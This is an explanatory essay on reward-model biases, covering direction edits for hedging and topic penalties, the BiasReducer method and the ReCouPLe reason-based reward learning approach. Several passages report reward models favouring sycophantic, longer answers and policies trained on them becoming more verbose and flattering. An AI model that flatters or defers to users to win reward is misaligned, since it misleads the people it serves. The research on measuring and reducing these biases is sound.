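Agreement is like a topic in that it makes an answer better under some prompts and worse under others, which is a bad sign for removing the sustainability penalty by deleting a direction. But hedging is also like this, because doubt is appropriate in a wrong answer and unhelpful in a right one, and deleting its direction worked surprisingly well. After the edit, every model scored plain answers higher on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions it had ranked incorrectly. The models seem to have had this conditional preference before the edit, but a general penalty on hedging had hidden it.

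This can happen because the edit changes the reward gap between two matched answers by an amount that depends on how far the feature moves h in the direction p. If the feature moves h about equally under every prompt, the edit adds about the same number to every gap, which changes the main effect but not the interaction. Suppose mentioning sustainability changes the reward by −0.7 on irrelevant prompts and by −0.2 on relevant ones. Adding 0.45 to both gives −0.25 and +0.25, so the right answer now scores higher in each case. If both gaps are −0.7, any number large enough to make the gap positive on relevant prompts also makes it positive on irrelevant ones. A developer should therefore measure both gaps before deciding on an edit, and choose its strength to suit both kinds of prompt.

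The strength of the edit mattered in the audit too. In one test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version the model scored highest. They then measured how well this preferred confidence level correlated with whether the model had picked the correct answer over the wrong ones. A full edit raised the correlation for one Skywork model from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for another from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35. The full edit had removed useful information from that model's preference for stated confidence.

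*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of what to edit and how strongly. It changes only the weights that turn h into a reward. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (flattering or deferring to the user). A sparse autoencoder learns to recognise each attribute from measurements of the text, such as word counts, and for most attributes also from rewrites that deliberately increase or reduce it. The method then finds the direction in h that varies with the attribute and reduces the reward's dependence on it. It selects the edit that changes rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a set amount.

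For each new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they influence the rewards there and applies up to four edits, without knowing which answers people preferred. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 67.0% to 73.9% on a benchmark of superficial biases, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of LMArena pairs in which the answer people chose was shorter and had no more formatting than the other. On all three, the average gain was larger than that from further training with RRM, the data-based method mentioned earlier, although RRM did better for two of the five models on the benchmark of superficial biases.

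These benchmarks consist largely of pairs in which a superficial attribute points to the worse answer, so a reward model that ignores the attribute has an advantage. On the LMArena pairs, the edited models averaged about 50%, the score expected from guessing. The results for policies are more persuasive. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from an average of 274 words to 331 after training with an unedited reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. A separate language model, acting as judge, rated the answers of the policy trained with the edited model slightly higher in quality and found them less sycophantic. This doesn't contradict the audit's finding that agreement is hard to edit out, since a lower sycophancy rating doesn't show whether the policy also agreed less often with users who were right.

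Topics are not among the seven attributes, and adding sustainability would expose a weakness in the safeguards. A ranking by influence can't distinguish a topic that should strongly affect rewards from one that shouldn't. The accuracy check would also favor keeping the penalty. If the held-out data resembled Community Alignment, the penalty would help the model predict people's choices on nearly all the prompts, so weakening it would appear to make the model worse.

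### Reasons written by annotators

The label on the tuxedo comparison doesn't record why the annotator rejected the other answer, but a written reason could. "I asked what to wear and it gave me a lecture" shows that the annotator objected to getting a lecture in response to a question about clothes. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe ReCouPLe, a method that trains reward models on comparisons with reasons attached. They developed it for robots, where the answers are trajectories, or recorded sequences of observations and movements.

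In their example, a robot arm should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. In every training comparison the large box is red and the small one blue, so a reward model can fit the data perfectly by rewarding red. A model that does this will choose wrongly when the large box is blue. The annotator's reason, that the arm picked up the large box, identifies size as the feature that matters.

ReCouPLe turns each reason into a vector ψ with a fixed language model. It represents the trajectory as a vector φ and the task description as a vector θ, and the reward is φ · θ. The method splits φ into a part along ψ and a part at right angles to it, which also splits the reward in two. Training pushes the part of the reward along ψ to account for the annotator's choice. It also pushes the other part to be equal for both trajectories or, in a looser version, to differ less than the part along ψ. Another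 term limits how much of the total reward can come from the reason, so that the model doesn't discard the other information it needs about the task.

The part of the reward that comes from the reason works out as

(φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖²

where ‖ψ‖ is the length of ψ. The first factor measures how strongly the trajectory shows the feature named in the reason, and the second how closely that feature matches the task. Their product is an interaction, since the same feature can count for a lot in one task and for nothing in another. In a chatbot version, the prompt might take the place of the task description. Low environmental impact would then count for more when the user asks for low-impact clothes than when the user asks for a tuxedo.

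Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot tasks, including one in which they swapped the colours after training. Its accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the methods they compared it with, and robots trained with its rewards performed up to twice as well on new tasks. The result on new tasks matters more for topics, because a reason such as "avoids collisions" applies to many tasks, and the model can use what it learned about that reason in one task on another. The reason "it answered my question" could apply in the same way across conversations about clothes, cooking and heating, so a model could learn relevance without any comparisons about the environment.

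The ReCouPLe experiments did not include chat answers, and reasons for preferring one chat answer to another are harder to use. A robot either hits an obstacle or avoids it, but judging whether an answer meets a request requires reading both. The part of the model that represents the answer would therefore also need the prompt as input, which it does not get in ReCouPLe. Similarity between vectors may also reflect little more than whether their subjects are similar. If so, an answer that covers emissions would again get no credit for doing so when the homeowner never mentions them.

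Community Alignment would be a natural dataset to try this on, since its annotators wrote reasons for 44% of the comparisons. But Movva and colleagues caution that these explanations are often brief or noisy and that people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately. A short reason can also make the problem worse. If an annotator writes only "too much about sustainability", a method that takes the reason literally will penalize the topic more strongly than it would with the label alone. It might be better to ask annotators whether they would have welcomed the rejected answer if the user had asked about the environment. A yes would suggest that they rejected the answer because the topic was irrelevant to the prompt, and a no would suggest that they dislike the topic, but in both cases they would be guessing about a conversation they never had.
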